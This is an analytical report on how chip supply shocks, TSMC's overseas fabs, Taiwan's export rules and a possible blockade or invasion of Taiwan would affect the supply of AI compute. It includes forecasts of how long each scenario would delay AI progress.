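If EUV had failed, chips would have had fewer transistors, but specialised AI chips might have arrived earlier. Hooker argues that designers had little reason to build them while each new generation of CPUs made every program much faster. If CPUs had improved more slowly, chips designed for neural networks would have been a better investment, and they could have made up for part of the lost compute.

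The lack of a neutral foundry could have changed AI's methods much more. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million and of building a factory at about $7 billion in 2017. A small company could afford to try an unusual design only if someone else owned the factory. Without foundries, most chips might have come from a few large manufacturers such as Intel, and researchers might have spent longer on methods that run well on CPUs.

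Those methods would not necessarily have been worse. Capsule networks, a design for image recognition meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on graphics chips and Google's TPUs, so few people can afford to test them at a large scale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that companies may neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds, because they have tuned their chips to transformers. In principle, a different industry could have reached transformative AI sooner.

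The hardware lottery may delay good ideas more often than it stops them from ever succeeding. Neural networks succeeded despite decades of unsuitable hardware, and chip designers then adapted to them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are common, which gives manufacturers a market. In 2020, Hooker suspected that making neural networks larger was running into diminishing returns, and compared it to building a ladder to the moon. Neural networks have since improved far more than this comparison suggested, which weakens the case that graphics chips led the field down a poor path. A better path may still have existed, and Hooker warns that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

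### How errors grow with time

In chipmaking, replacements have often appeared when they were needed. Immersion lithography replaced 157 nm light, and two groups in different countries proposed EUV in the same year. Such examples can make progress look more certain than it was, because nobody can list the inventions that never appeared.

Small errors also add up. If an estimate of compute growth is off by 5% a year, always in the same direction, the error amounts to 2.5 months of AI progress over four years, but about two years of progress over the 39 years since TSMC's founding. If the errors were random, many would cancel out, leaving only about four months over the same 39 years. But an early lead in chipmaking tends to grow, so the errors may not cancel. The estimates for EUV cover only a few years of AI, so they are much more reliable than those for a world without TSMC.

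The estimates also assume that spending on AI would have been the same. That is reasonable for EUV, because ChatGPT and GPT-4, the models that set off the investment boom, were trained on chips made without it. Investors would have had the same reason to spend heavily in 2023. But if the lack of a foundry had held back graphics chips in the 1990s, both the models and the boom would probably have come later.

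## How quickly lost chip production can be replaced

An earthquake that stops Taiwan's fabs for a few days barely changes the supply of AI chips. If an earthquake wrecked the fabs, replacing the lost production would take years, because it would require new buildings, machines with long waiting lists, and people who know how to run them. So far, production at the newest nodes has had only short interruptions.

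### Shocks that passed in weeks

| Shock | What stopped | Chip output lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | Power and fabs in Hsinchu | Up to two weeks of production | About two weeks |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | TSMC's fabs across Taiwan | Scrapped wafers; TSMC lost about $92 million | Three days |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | TSMC's fabs, mainly in the south | Scrapped wafers; TSMC lost about $161 million | A few days |
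| War in Ukraine, 2022 | About half the world's chip-grade neon | No clear loss | Stocks and other suppliers filled the gap |
| Floods at Spruce Pine, September 2024 | Most of the world's purest quartz | No clear loss | Production restarted in about two weeks |

The 1999 earthquake killed about 2,400 people. It cut power to the science park in Hsinchu, where TSMC and UMC had their fabs, and broke quartz tubes inside the furnaces, but the fabs stayed standing. TSMC recovered much faster after the 2024 earthquake, with more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and no damage to its EUV machines. The losses for 2024 and 2025 are net of insurance, so the full damage was greater. Each of these net losses equals only about half a day of TSMC's sales at the time.

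The lasers in DUV machines use neon. Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped production at two companies, in Mariupol and Odesa, that together made about half of the neon pure enough for chips. Prices rose steeply, but chipmakers had built up stocks and found other suppliers after an earlier spike in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea.

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made from quartz mined in Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, and few other deposits are as pure. Hurricane Helene flooded the town and cut its roads and power, but did little damage to the mines and processing plants. Downstream manufacturers had enough quartz and crucibles in stock to last until supply resumed.

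The war on Iran that began in February 2026 was potentially more serious. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers during etching, and it has supplied a similar share of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas. Ships carry both through the Strait of Hormuz, next to Iran. Taiwan generates almost half of its electricity from gas and usually has less than two weeks' supply in storage.

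In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, called the effect of the conflict manageable because the company had varied suppliers and safety stocks, according to *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026). TSMC's results support him. Its sales rose 16% between the second and third quarters, to $46.7 billion, and it shipped more wafers, as 张 reported from the October earnings call. Any drop in the helium or gas reaching Taiwan was too small to reduce TSMC's output noticeably.

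All these recoveries were quick because the fabs and their staff survived. Engineers could inspect the machines, replace broken parts and restart a process they already knew. When a material ran short, the fabs could work from stocks while buyers looked for another source. But stocks eventually run out, and chipmakers don't keep spare fabs that could take over if one were destroyed.

### What it takes to replace a fab

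In March 2021 a fire at a Renesas fab that made car chips in Naka, Japan, damaged about 20 machines beyond repair. Suppliers rushed replacements to the site, and Renesas restarted production within a month. The fab returned to its earlier output just over three months after the fire.

Five months before that, a fire had burned for three days at a fab in Nobeoka owned by AKM, which made chips for audio equipment. AKM turned to other manufacturers, including Renesas, and some of its customers redesigned their products around different chips. These were old types of chip that many companies could make, whereas Nvidia would have far fewer alternative manufacturers.

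A new advanced fab usually takes two to three years to build, even under normal conditions. Construction can be slower outside Taiwan. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2025 that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, partly because of permits. In an emergency, a government could waive many of the permit requirements.

It would be harder to hurry the machines. TSMC's suppliers in Arizona include ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, according to TSMC, and each of them has its own order book and suppliers. EUV machines are the clearest example. Chipmakers should have about 340 of them by the end of 2026. Suppose half are in TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. ASML expects to be able to make about 85 standard machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so replacing 170 would take its entire output for about 21 months:

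85 machines in 12 months, then 85 more at 110 a year in about 9 months

While ASML made the replacement lithography machines, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers would get none. Builders could put up the new fabs at the same time, so the two delays would mostly overlap. But the fabs would also need machines for etching, deposition and inspection, and one missing machine of any essential type can hold up the whole line.

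Chemicals and gases are easier to find than EUV machines, but a new site still has to arrange local supplies of the right purity. Wei said that some chemicals cost five times as much in Arizona as in Taiwan. It was cheaper for TSMC to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Phoenix.

Experienced engineers may be the hardest part to replace. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ only 6,000 people, but those people have to tune hundreds of steps until most of the chips work. A team that has run the same process elsewhere can avoid many of the early mistakes that a new team with the same machines would probably repeat.

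### What Arizona has taken so far

TSMC announced in May 2020 that it would build its first advanced American site in Phoenix. It planned to spend $12 billion and to make 20,000 wafers a month from 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. Volume production began in late 2024 on a 4 nm process, four and a half years after the announcement.

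The first fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority, a state agency that promotes investment. But TSMC was copying a process it already ran at home, where it had made chips of the 5 nm family, which includes 4 nm, since 2020. In 2024 about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. If Taiwan lost its fabs and engineers, a new site would have no working fab to copy and no experienced staff to bring in, so it could take longer than Arizona did.

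| Arizona fab | Process | Progress by December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025; TSMC is installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | Machines due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | Early construction | No public date |
| Fifth | 2 nm or newer | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No public date |

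A16 is a later, roughly 1.6 nm-class process. The dates for the first, second, third and fifth fabs come mostly from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and those for installing machines from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

TSMC is getting faster at bringing new fabs into production. The first fab received its first machines in December 2022 and took about two years to reach volume production. The second should take less than a year from the same stage. If the third matched that pace, it would be producing by the summer of 2028. But the second fab will still reach volume production about two years after its structure was completed. GeekRadar points out that customers also have to check their own designs on the new line.

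Fabs are also quicker to build in Taiwan. In October 2026 TSMC said it had decided to build another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, though some planning had presumably been done beforehand. The new fab can draw on the workforce and suppliers of a site that already makes 3 nm chips.

TSMC has formally committed $265 billion to Arizona. In July, the Department of Commerce (2026) counted $65 billion from earlier plans, $100 billion from March 2025 and a new $100 billion, and said the total would pay for 12 facilities. At the groundbreaking on 4 December, Wei announced an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this brought the investment to $365 billion. TSMC then clarified that Wei was referring to the money it had already announced in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not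 increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

Most of that money will not produce chips for years. Between December 2020 and September 2026, Taiwan's government approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investments (Focus Taiwan, *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020*, 2026), about a sixth of the commitment. The schedule for the earlier $165 billion plan already ran beyond 2030 (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026).

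Construction time seems to be a bigger obstacle than cost, because fabs take years to build even when money is available. TSMC expects its newer overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026 and by three or four points in the next few years. On revenue of about $176 billion, two points come to roughly $3.5 billion. TSMC can afford the expansion, since its gross margin was still 66% in the third quarter.

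### How much of TSMC's output Arizona could cover

TSMC doesn't publish Arizona's share of its advanced output, but it can be estimated roughly. The original plan was for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Epoch AI estimates 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the 3 to 5 nm nodes in 2025, and TSMC makes about 90% of these, or around 3 million. Arizona's share would then be about 8%, or 12% if the fab had grown to 30,000 wafers a month. Both shares would be slightly lower if the total included the 2 nm wafers that TSMC now makes in Taiwan.

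Apple's orders suggest that the estimate of 20,000 wafers a month is plausible. Apple says the Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If a wafer yields 600 working chips (an assumption that suits a phone processor), Apple needs about 170,000 wafers a year, or 14,000 a month. Some of its chips are smaller, which would reduce the number of wafers, but Apple is probably using a large part of the fab's output. In an emergency, TSMC could give Apple's share to AI chips, but only to designs made for its 4 nm process. These include Nvidia's Blackwell processors but not its newer Rubin processors, which need a 3 nm process that Arizona won't have until 2027.

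Forecasts of Arizona's future share are modest:

- Taiwan's economy ministry expects the United States to have 15% of TSMC's production below 5 nm in 2030 and 20% in 2036, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026). Almost all the rest would stay in Taiwan.
- The economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15% of TSMC's advanced production to have moved to the United States by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, as Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026) reports.

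Both forecasts come from Taiwan, where officials want to reassure the public that TSMC isn't leaving. They also predate the $100 billion that TSMC added in July. But most of that money is for fabs that will open late in the decade or later, so it may not change the 2030 figure much.

Arizona's share grows slowly because TSMC is expanding in Taiwan too. In October it was planning to build 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. If the plants were all the same size, about 30% of the new capacity would be overseas, including some in Japan. TSMC has upgraded its second fab in Kumamoto to 3 nm, with production due in 2028. According to TrendForce, this fab will probably serve as a backup for the large one in Tainan. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the Kumamoto fab would raise the overseas share by only one or two percentage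 points. In July he predicted that the United States would never have as many of these plants as Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

Arizona also depends on Taiwan to finish its AI chips. A Blackwell wafer made in Phoenix still needs CoWoS packaging, which TSMC does almost entirely in Taiwan. TSMC only began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Amkor is building another packaging plant nearby and plans to start production in 2028. If production in Taiwan stopped before these plants opened, Arizona could keep making wafers but would have few places to package them.

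Packaging should be easier to replace than wafer production, judging by how quickly TSMC expanded CoWoS after 2023. But it did so with its own experienced staff and suppliers, most of them in Taiwan.

### Taiwan's limits on moving its newest nodes

Taiwan's government doesn't want TSMC to become easy to replace. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries have a reason to protect the island because they need its chips, an idea known as the "silicon shield". In January 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington aimed to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States by the end of Trump's term. He threatened tariffs of up to 100% if companies didn't move enough of it. Taiwanese officials refused to relocate the island's science parks, but said TSMC could expand abroad if its most advanced technology stayed at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan rejects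 possibility of transferring 40 percent of the island's semiconductor capacity*.

Before 2025 Taiwan did not explicitly restrict exports of its advanced manufacturing processes, according to TechSpot. An amended industrial law requires companies to get approval for major investments abroad and lets the economy ministry attach conditions. The law is worded generally, but the premier, Cho Jung-tai, confirmed that its main target is TSMC (heise online, *Now official*). The government published the amendments in May 2025 and left the cabinet to decide when the article on investment abroad would take effect (Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025).

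Cho said the government would apply an "N-1" rule, which lets a company use a process abroad only if the process is at least one generation behind the newest in Taiwan. Officials later considered a stricter "N-2" rule, which would require a two-generation gap and could slow TSMC's American expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*.

The effect of each rule depends on when new generations arrive. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020, at 3 nm in 2022 and at 2 nm in late 2025. Its next full generation, A14, is due in 2028. Suppose new generations continue to arrive every three years and a process can move abroad as soon as Taiwan is far enough ahead:

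| Process | Earliest start abroad under N-1 | Earliest start abroad under N-2 | TSMC's schedule in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm family, including 4 nm | 2022 | Late 2025 | Started in late 2024 |
| 3 nm | Late 2025 | 2028 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 2 nm | 2028 | About 2031 | By the end of the decade |
| A14 | About 2031 | About 2034 | No public date |

On these assumptions, N-1 hardly interferes with TSMC's plans. N-2 would delay the 3 nm fab by several months or more and push 2 nm production into the 2030s. But if Taiwan counted A16 as a separate generation, even N-2 might allow 3 nm production in Arizona on schedule. The government could also make exceptions under pressure from Washington.

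On the day TSMC announced the extra $100 billion for its American plan, Taiwan's government again said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). If Taiwan's production stopped, Arizona's chips would still be useful even if they were one generation behind, and the main problem would be how few of them there were. But if the engineers who develop new processes also stayed in Taiwan, Arizona might have trouble moving beyond the node it already had.

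### What Samsung, Intel and Rapidus could add

Samsung and Intel already have working fabs at the newest nodes, so they could start replacing lost production before anyone finished a new fab. But their scale limits how much they could replace. Samsung's foundry business would have to grow to about four times its present size to replace just a quarter of TSMC's sales. Customers would also have to redesign their chips before switching.

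Samsung can supply more of what an AI chip needs than any other company, since it makes processors and HBM and does advanced packaging. Press reports put its 2 nm yields at 50–60% in late 2025, better than at 3 nm but well below TSMC's usual level. Its most important AI customer is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for chips to be made at Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas. Tesla wants the chips mainly for cars and robots. The contract gives Samsung the large customer it had lacked, one that can fill an advanced American fab and help it improve its yields.

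Intel makes chips in Arizona with its 18A process, which it considers a rival to TSMC's 2 nm process. The first product was an Intel laptop processor. In October 2025 Intel told investors that yields were good enough to supply customers but too low for normal profits, and would probably not reach the industry's usual standard until 2027. Microsoft has agreed to use 18A for a chip. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel in 2025 but did not promise to use its fabs.

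Intel had warned that year that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, if it couldn't find a major outside customer. That would have left TSMC with one fewer competitor at the leading edge. Intel was quicker to adopt ASML's High-NA machines, which TSMC doesn't plan to use until 2030, when Wei expects them to be mature and affordable enough for volume production. He denies that waiting puts TSMC at a disadvantage. In a sudden shortage, Intel's packaging might be more useful than its wafers, because Intel can join dies made by other companies.

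Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, is developing a 2 nm process with IBM at a site in Hokkaido. It produced its first working transistors there in July 2025 and plans volume production in 2027. Because it has never made chips in volume, it still has to do the slow work of raising yields, some of which TSMC's Arizona staff could skip. Even if it meets its schedule, it will probably be too small for several years to replace much of Taiwan's output.

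These companies and TSMC's American fabs will spread production out somewhat. TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, according to SemiMedia. This is much higher than the ministry's 15% because it includes Intel and Samsung as well as TSMC, and it may also count older nodes as advanced. The figure measures capacity, so it includes fabs with low yields or few customers. AI companies could use less than the full 28% until their designs work on those production lines.

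## How long a halt in Taiwan would delay AI

A halt, meaning the loss of most or all of Taiwan's advanced chip output for months or years, would slow AI because for several years Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fabs could replace only part of that output. The delay would depend mainly on how long the halt lasted. A blockade that left the fabs intact might delay AI by a few months. An invasion that destroyed them might delay it by one to three years, though that range depends on assumptions nobody can test in advance.

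### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could restrict Taiwan's trade without starting a war. In a quarantine, its coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for the island. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, by the American think tank CSIS, describes this as a way for China to show that it controls Taiwan without sealing it off. RAND's *Implications of a Coercive Quarantine of Taiwan* (2022) also assumes that China would not try to cut off food and supplies completely. In a blockade, the Chinese armed forces would try to stop most traffic. In an invasion, they would try to take the island.

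| | Quarantine | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs | Undamaged, probably running | Undamaged, but short of power and materials | Probably destroyed or unusable |
| Staff | At work | Mostly in Taiwan, though foreign engineers may leave | Scattered, or unwilling to work for an occupier |
| Energy | Arrives late, unless China singles out fuel | Gas could run out within weeks | Largely cut off |
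| Shipping | Continues, with inspections | Mostly stops | Stops |
| Likely halt in chip output | None, or a few weeks | As long as the blockade, plus time to restart | Years |

A quarantine could easily become more severe. Taiwan's gas stocks last less than two weeks, so a coast guard that turned back only gas tankers could stop the fabs. 19FortyFive warns that restricting energy imports could cripple the economy. Shipowners might also choose to stay away. In a Small Wars Journal scenario, China calls its operation law enforcement and seizes several ships, and commercial traffic to Taiwan then stops.

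China might instead try to keep the fabs running. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, it makes ships stop at Chinese ports for inspection, but Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments and the fuel for the fabs' power plants are safe. China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power, as the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out, so it would have its own reason to keep the fabs running. Chip output might then barely fall, though China could threaten to cut it off at any time.

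After a blockade, the same engineers could restart the same machines. Restarting took about two weeks after the 1999 earthquake cut power to Hsinchu. It would probably take longer after several months, since the machines would have gone without maintenance and the fabs would have to restock their chemicals. An invasion would be much worse because the damage would outlast the fighting. According to the forum post, one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry, and China probably could not win the cooperation of TSMC's employees even if some fabs survived.

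### How likely a halt is

Forecasts of a conflict cover different events and periods. As of November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus who answered casens's question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 10% chance by 2028. On a related question, users gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035, but only 90 people had answered it, compared with 886 for the invasion question.

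Two betting markets cover only invasion. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks Polymarket, where people bet real money, and Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* uses play money. Continuum Economics' *Taiwan* is a consultancy's assessment made after President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* covers only the six months from November 2025.

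The last column of the table converts each forecast into a yearly chance, assuming the same risk every year.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Probability | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | 1% | 2% |
| casens (Metaculus) | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion by 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| casens (Metaculus) | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
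| Manifold | May 2026 | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | 10% |
| Orrery (Polymarket) | July 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
| Continuum Economics | After May 2026 | Invasion or full blockade in 2027 | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Continuum Economics | After May 2026 | Temporary quarantine in 2027 | 10–15% | 10–15% |

Some of the spread comes from the markets themselves. Trading on the Polymarket question was light, at about $16,000 in a day, so a few people could move the price. Manifold's market resolves according to the Metaculus question, but its price implies about twice the yearly risk. Manifold's traders may expect more danger in 2028 and 2029, or be less careful with play money.

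Specialists disagree more about China's intentions than about its weapons. ASPI, an Australian think tank, reports significant Chinese military gains in 2025 in *Xi's Taiwan scorecard* but still expects Xi to prefer pressure short of war. US intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that China has no fixed timeline for an invasion and would rather unify with Taiwan by other means, according to Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026).

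Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, finds the construction boom in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, hard to reconcile with an imminent war. The boom includes an airport three kilometres from an island that Taiwan controls. But a government can build airports while preparing for war. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, thinks Xi is likely to hold back as long as Taiwan does not declare independence or cross another of China's red lines. It also cautions that Mao went to war in 1950 and 1962, even though China was badly prepared, because he saw an immediate threat.

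Estimates also depend on what the United States would do. Continuum Economics cites war games suggesting that China could lose if American forces intervened, and thinks Xi is too cautious to take that risk. It had earlier cut its estimated probability of an invasion in 2027 from 20% to 10%. A quarantine would be less risky for China. In a CSIS survey, only 13% of the American experts and 9% of the Taiwanese experts were completely confident that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine.

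Many specialists therefore worry more about the options short of invasion. CSIS considers a quarantine the most likely of the three in the near term. In a 2023 CSIS survey, experts rated a blockade slightly more likely than an invasion within five years (*How China Could Blockade Taiwan*). US senator Tammy Duckworth thinks China may impose an economic blockade in 2028 and present it as a maritime safety measure (Focus Taiwan, *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028*, 2026). Taiwan elects its president and parliament in January 2028.

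A yearly chance of perhaps 5–10% seems reasonable for an invasion or full blockade, with a blockade more likely than an invasion. The chip industry may affect these odds. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) discusses whether dependence on companies like ASML deters war. If it does, moving production out of Taiwan could make a halt more likely but less harmful.

### What happens to the stock of chips

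AI companies would keep the chips they already had. But much of the world's computing power is always new. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a stock of 100 today was 40 a year ago, so 60% of it is less than a year old.

At the moment of a halt, chips are arriving fast enough to add about 92% to the stock in a year, even if the pace stops rising. (The figure is the natural logarithm of 2.5.) If only a share *s* of that output survives, then after *T* years

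stock = 1 + 0.92 × *s* × *T*

where 1 is the stock when the halt began. Suppose output drops to a tenth and stays there for two years. The stock grows to 1 + 0.92 × 0.1 × 2, or 1.18, an increase of 18%. Without the halt it would have grown 6.25-fold. The world then has 5.3 times less computing power than it would have had, and at 2.5-fold a year, that is 1.8 years of growth.

The next table varies both assumptions. The figures are illustrative, and they leave out chips that break or wear out.

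| Share of output that survives | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 5 months behind | 11 months | 22 months | 44 months |
| A quarter | 5 months | 9 months | 19 months | 39 months |
| Half | 3 months | 7 months | 15 months | 34 months |

These are delays in compute. AI progress would be delayed by the same amount if algorithmic progress slowed too, and by a little under half as much if it didn't. After two years at a tenth of normal output, for example, the delay would be 10 months instead of 22.

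The delay depends far more on how long the halt lasts than on how much of the world's chip output continues. Even if half continued, a four-year halt would leave the stock of compute almost three years behind its trend, because the stock would otherwise have grown 39-fold in that time.

A tenth may be too high for the first few months. Most packaging takes place in Taiwan, so AI chips made elsewhere might sit unfinished. The share could be higher later. At their originally planned rate, Arizona's fabs could make about 60% as many advanced wafers as the four big American designers used in 2025. But those designers need many more now, and the fabs can't yet make Nvidia's newest processors. The remaining wafers would have to be diverted from customers such as phone makers, because few fabs are idle. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* estimates that demand for leading-edge wafers is already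 110–120% of capacity.

A gradual recovery is more realistic than a flat line. If AI chip output were 10% of its old level in the first year after an invasion, 30% in the second, 60% in the third and 100% in the fourth, the stock would grow 2.8-fold over those four years. That would leave compute 2.9 years behind the old trend, and AI between 1.3 and 2.9 years behind, depending on how far algorithms could improve without new chips.

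The old trend might not have lasted even without a halt. TSMC's capacity is growing slowly, and AI companies could run short of money or electricity. If the stock of compute would have doubled only every 18 months, the same halt would leave it about 21 months behind instead of 35.

### From 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of the damage vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a 2022 discussion's prediction that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s "for perhaps 15 years".

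If a tenth of output survived throughout, compute would end up about 18 months behind in the first case and 14 years behind in the second. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in recovery time, and they seem to measure the recovery of different things.

"Catching up with TSMC" most naturally means matching its technology. Twenty months is plausible for that, since Samsung and Intel have already started making 2 nm-class chips, though with lower yields. It may still be optimistic, because the Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies with billions of dollars to spend have so far failed to catch up. A rival that matched TSMC's process would also need enough fabs to serve TSMC's customers, which would take years to build and equip.

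The 15-year estimate is about production volume after the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry. It assumes that nobody could retrain Taiwan's engineers quickly, and that Samsung's and Intel's fabs would stop too, because they use materials and parts from Taiwan that would take years to replace. These are real dangers, and one missing chemical can hold up a whole factory.

But it is hard to believe that chipmaking would stay at its early-2000s level for 15 years. The best process then was 130 nm, and fabs in South Korea, the United States and Ireland can make chips many generations newer. Governments would also pay almost any price to replace a missing chemical. According to a comment on the forum post, the United States has worked since 2022 to reduce its dependence, and TSMC's Arizona fab is now running.

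A forecast of whether transformative AI would arrive by 2043 falls between these extremes. It included a war over Taiwan among several events that could derail transformative AI. The forecasters expected an invasion to cut TSMC's output for AI drastically for many years and to delay transformative AI by a few years. If transformative AI was otherwise likely to arrive in the five or ten years before 2043, they thought this delay had about an even chance of pushing it past the deadline.

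Critics replied that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung for its leading graphics chips. The forecasters answered that they had never assumed AI was impossible without TSMC, and that the delay they predicted came from a series of slow steps. Nvidia would have to get capacity at Samsung, which would first have to get out of its contracts with other customers. Engineers would then have to adapt the chip designs, make new masks and raise yields, while builders put up enough fabs to serve TSMC's other customers.

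The critics are right about the technology, since using chips one node older might delay AI by only two to five months. But they underestimate the problem of volume, because TSMC's foundry revenue is about 12 times Samsung's. If the fabs are destroyed, a delay of a few years is therefore more plausible than either 20 months or 15 years, although 20 months is close to the lower end of that range.

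*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another forum post, simulates an invasion in more detail, with start dates in March and November 2026. It assumes that American AI companies would receive new compute 12 to 18 times more slowly than before. It also considers whether the US government would give one company its rivals' chips, which would immediately multiply that company's compute by 2.5, equal to a year of normal growth. The most advanced AI project could therefore be delayed less than the industry as a whole.

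### The slump and the recovery

A halt would also damage the economy that pays for AI. A researcher at the body that runs the Hsinchu Science Park estimated that losing the park would cut world GDP by 6–10%, Tom's Hardware reported. For comparison, the 2022 discussion cited an estimate that the chip shortage of the pandemic years cut growth by 0.5–1%.

In the first year or two, this slump might hardly slow AI, because companies couldn't buy many chips however much money they had. It would matter more during rebuilding, when chipmakers would need tens of billions of dollars for each group of new fabs while their customers were poorer. A long blockade that left Taiwan's fabs standing could discourage investment more than their destruction would, because a peace agreement could bring TSMC back and leave the new fabs without orders.

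In a war, AI companies would also have to compete for the remaining chips with armies, which need them for weapons and communications, and with hospitals and power grids, which need replacements. But governments might spend heavily on AI for military use. On Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, traders put the chance that a war would speed AI up at 18%, though the market is tiny. Governments could use the extra money to hire researchers and take over existing data centres, but they couldn't quickly produce more chips, so a speed-up seems unlikely unless progress depends much less on compute than it has so far.

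When supply returns, AI could recover some of the lost time in a surge. How much depends on the level at which output resumes. Take the case of two years at a tenth of normal output:

- If output restarts at its level before the halt and grows as fast as it used to, compute is still 23 months behind a year later. The world has lost two years of growth and doesn't get them back.
- If output jumps straight to the level it would have reached without the halt, compute is only five months behind a year later, because the new chips soon dwarf the missing ones.

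AI is unlikely to catch up fully to where it would have been without a halt, but it could partly catch up after a blockade. ASML would go on building machines during the halt, and fabs outside Taiwan would go on expanding. If TSMC's fabs then reopened, their capacity would add to what had been built in the meantime. Companies could also have data centres and electricity ready, and better algorithms to run on the new chips. The surge would be smaller after an invasion, because ASML's machines would first have to replace the ones lost in Taiwan.

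### Whether the date of a halt matters

AI forecasts usually leave out the possibility of a war, or assume that any war would be about AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could act for reasons unrelated to AI, well before either government takes advanced AI seriously. A 10% chance of a two-year delay pushes the average forecast back by only 2.4 months, but for anyone planning around the next few years, the possibility of losing two years matters more than the average.

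The later a halt came, the more chips AI companies would already have. If the trend continued, they would have 2.5 times as many in a year and more than six times as many in two. At some point they might have enough to finish developing advanced AI without any new ones. Once AI does most AI research, existing chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, who might keep improving the algorithms.

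Suppose transformative AI is three years away with an uninterrupted supply of chips. A halt in Taiwan then cuts chip output to a tenth of its previous level for two years, after which output recovers fully and grows at its earlier rate.

| Start of the halt | Delay if algorithmic progress slows with compute | Delay if algorithms keep improving threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | 11 months |
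| In one year | 24 months | 10 months |
| In two years | 23 months | 8 months |
| Three months before transformative AI was due | 22 months | 2 months |

If AI progress needs more compute, the date a halt starts hardly affects the delay unless a company is already very close to its goal. One that is three months short still needs 26% more compute, and with so few chips arriving, it has to wait out almost the whole halt. If better algorithms can make up for the missing compute, a late halt causes very little delay. The table's right-hand column assumes no acceleration, so if AI researchers sped up algorithmic progress, even a halt two years from now might delay AI by only a few months.

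Nobody has yet shown that AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, so a halt in 2027 would probably delay AI by a large part of the time that the chips were missing.

A later halt could be worse. The 2043 forecasters imagined a future in which AI had become so valuable that Nvidia already filled Samsung's fabs as well as TSMC's. If Taiwan's fabs stopped then, Nvidia would have no spare capacity to turn to, whereas today it could at least outbid phone makers for space in Samsung's fabs. More fabs should be running outside Taiwan by 2030, but probably too few to make much difference.

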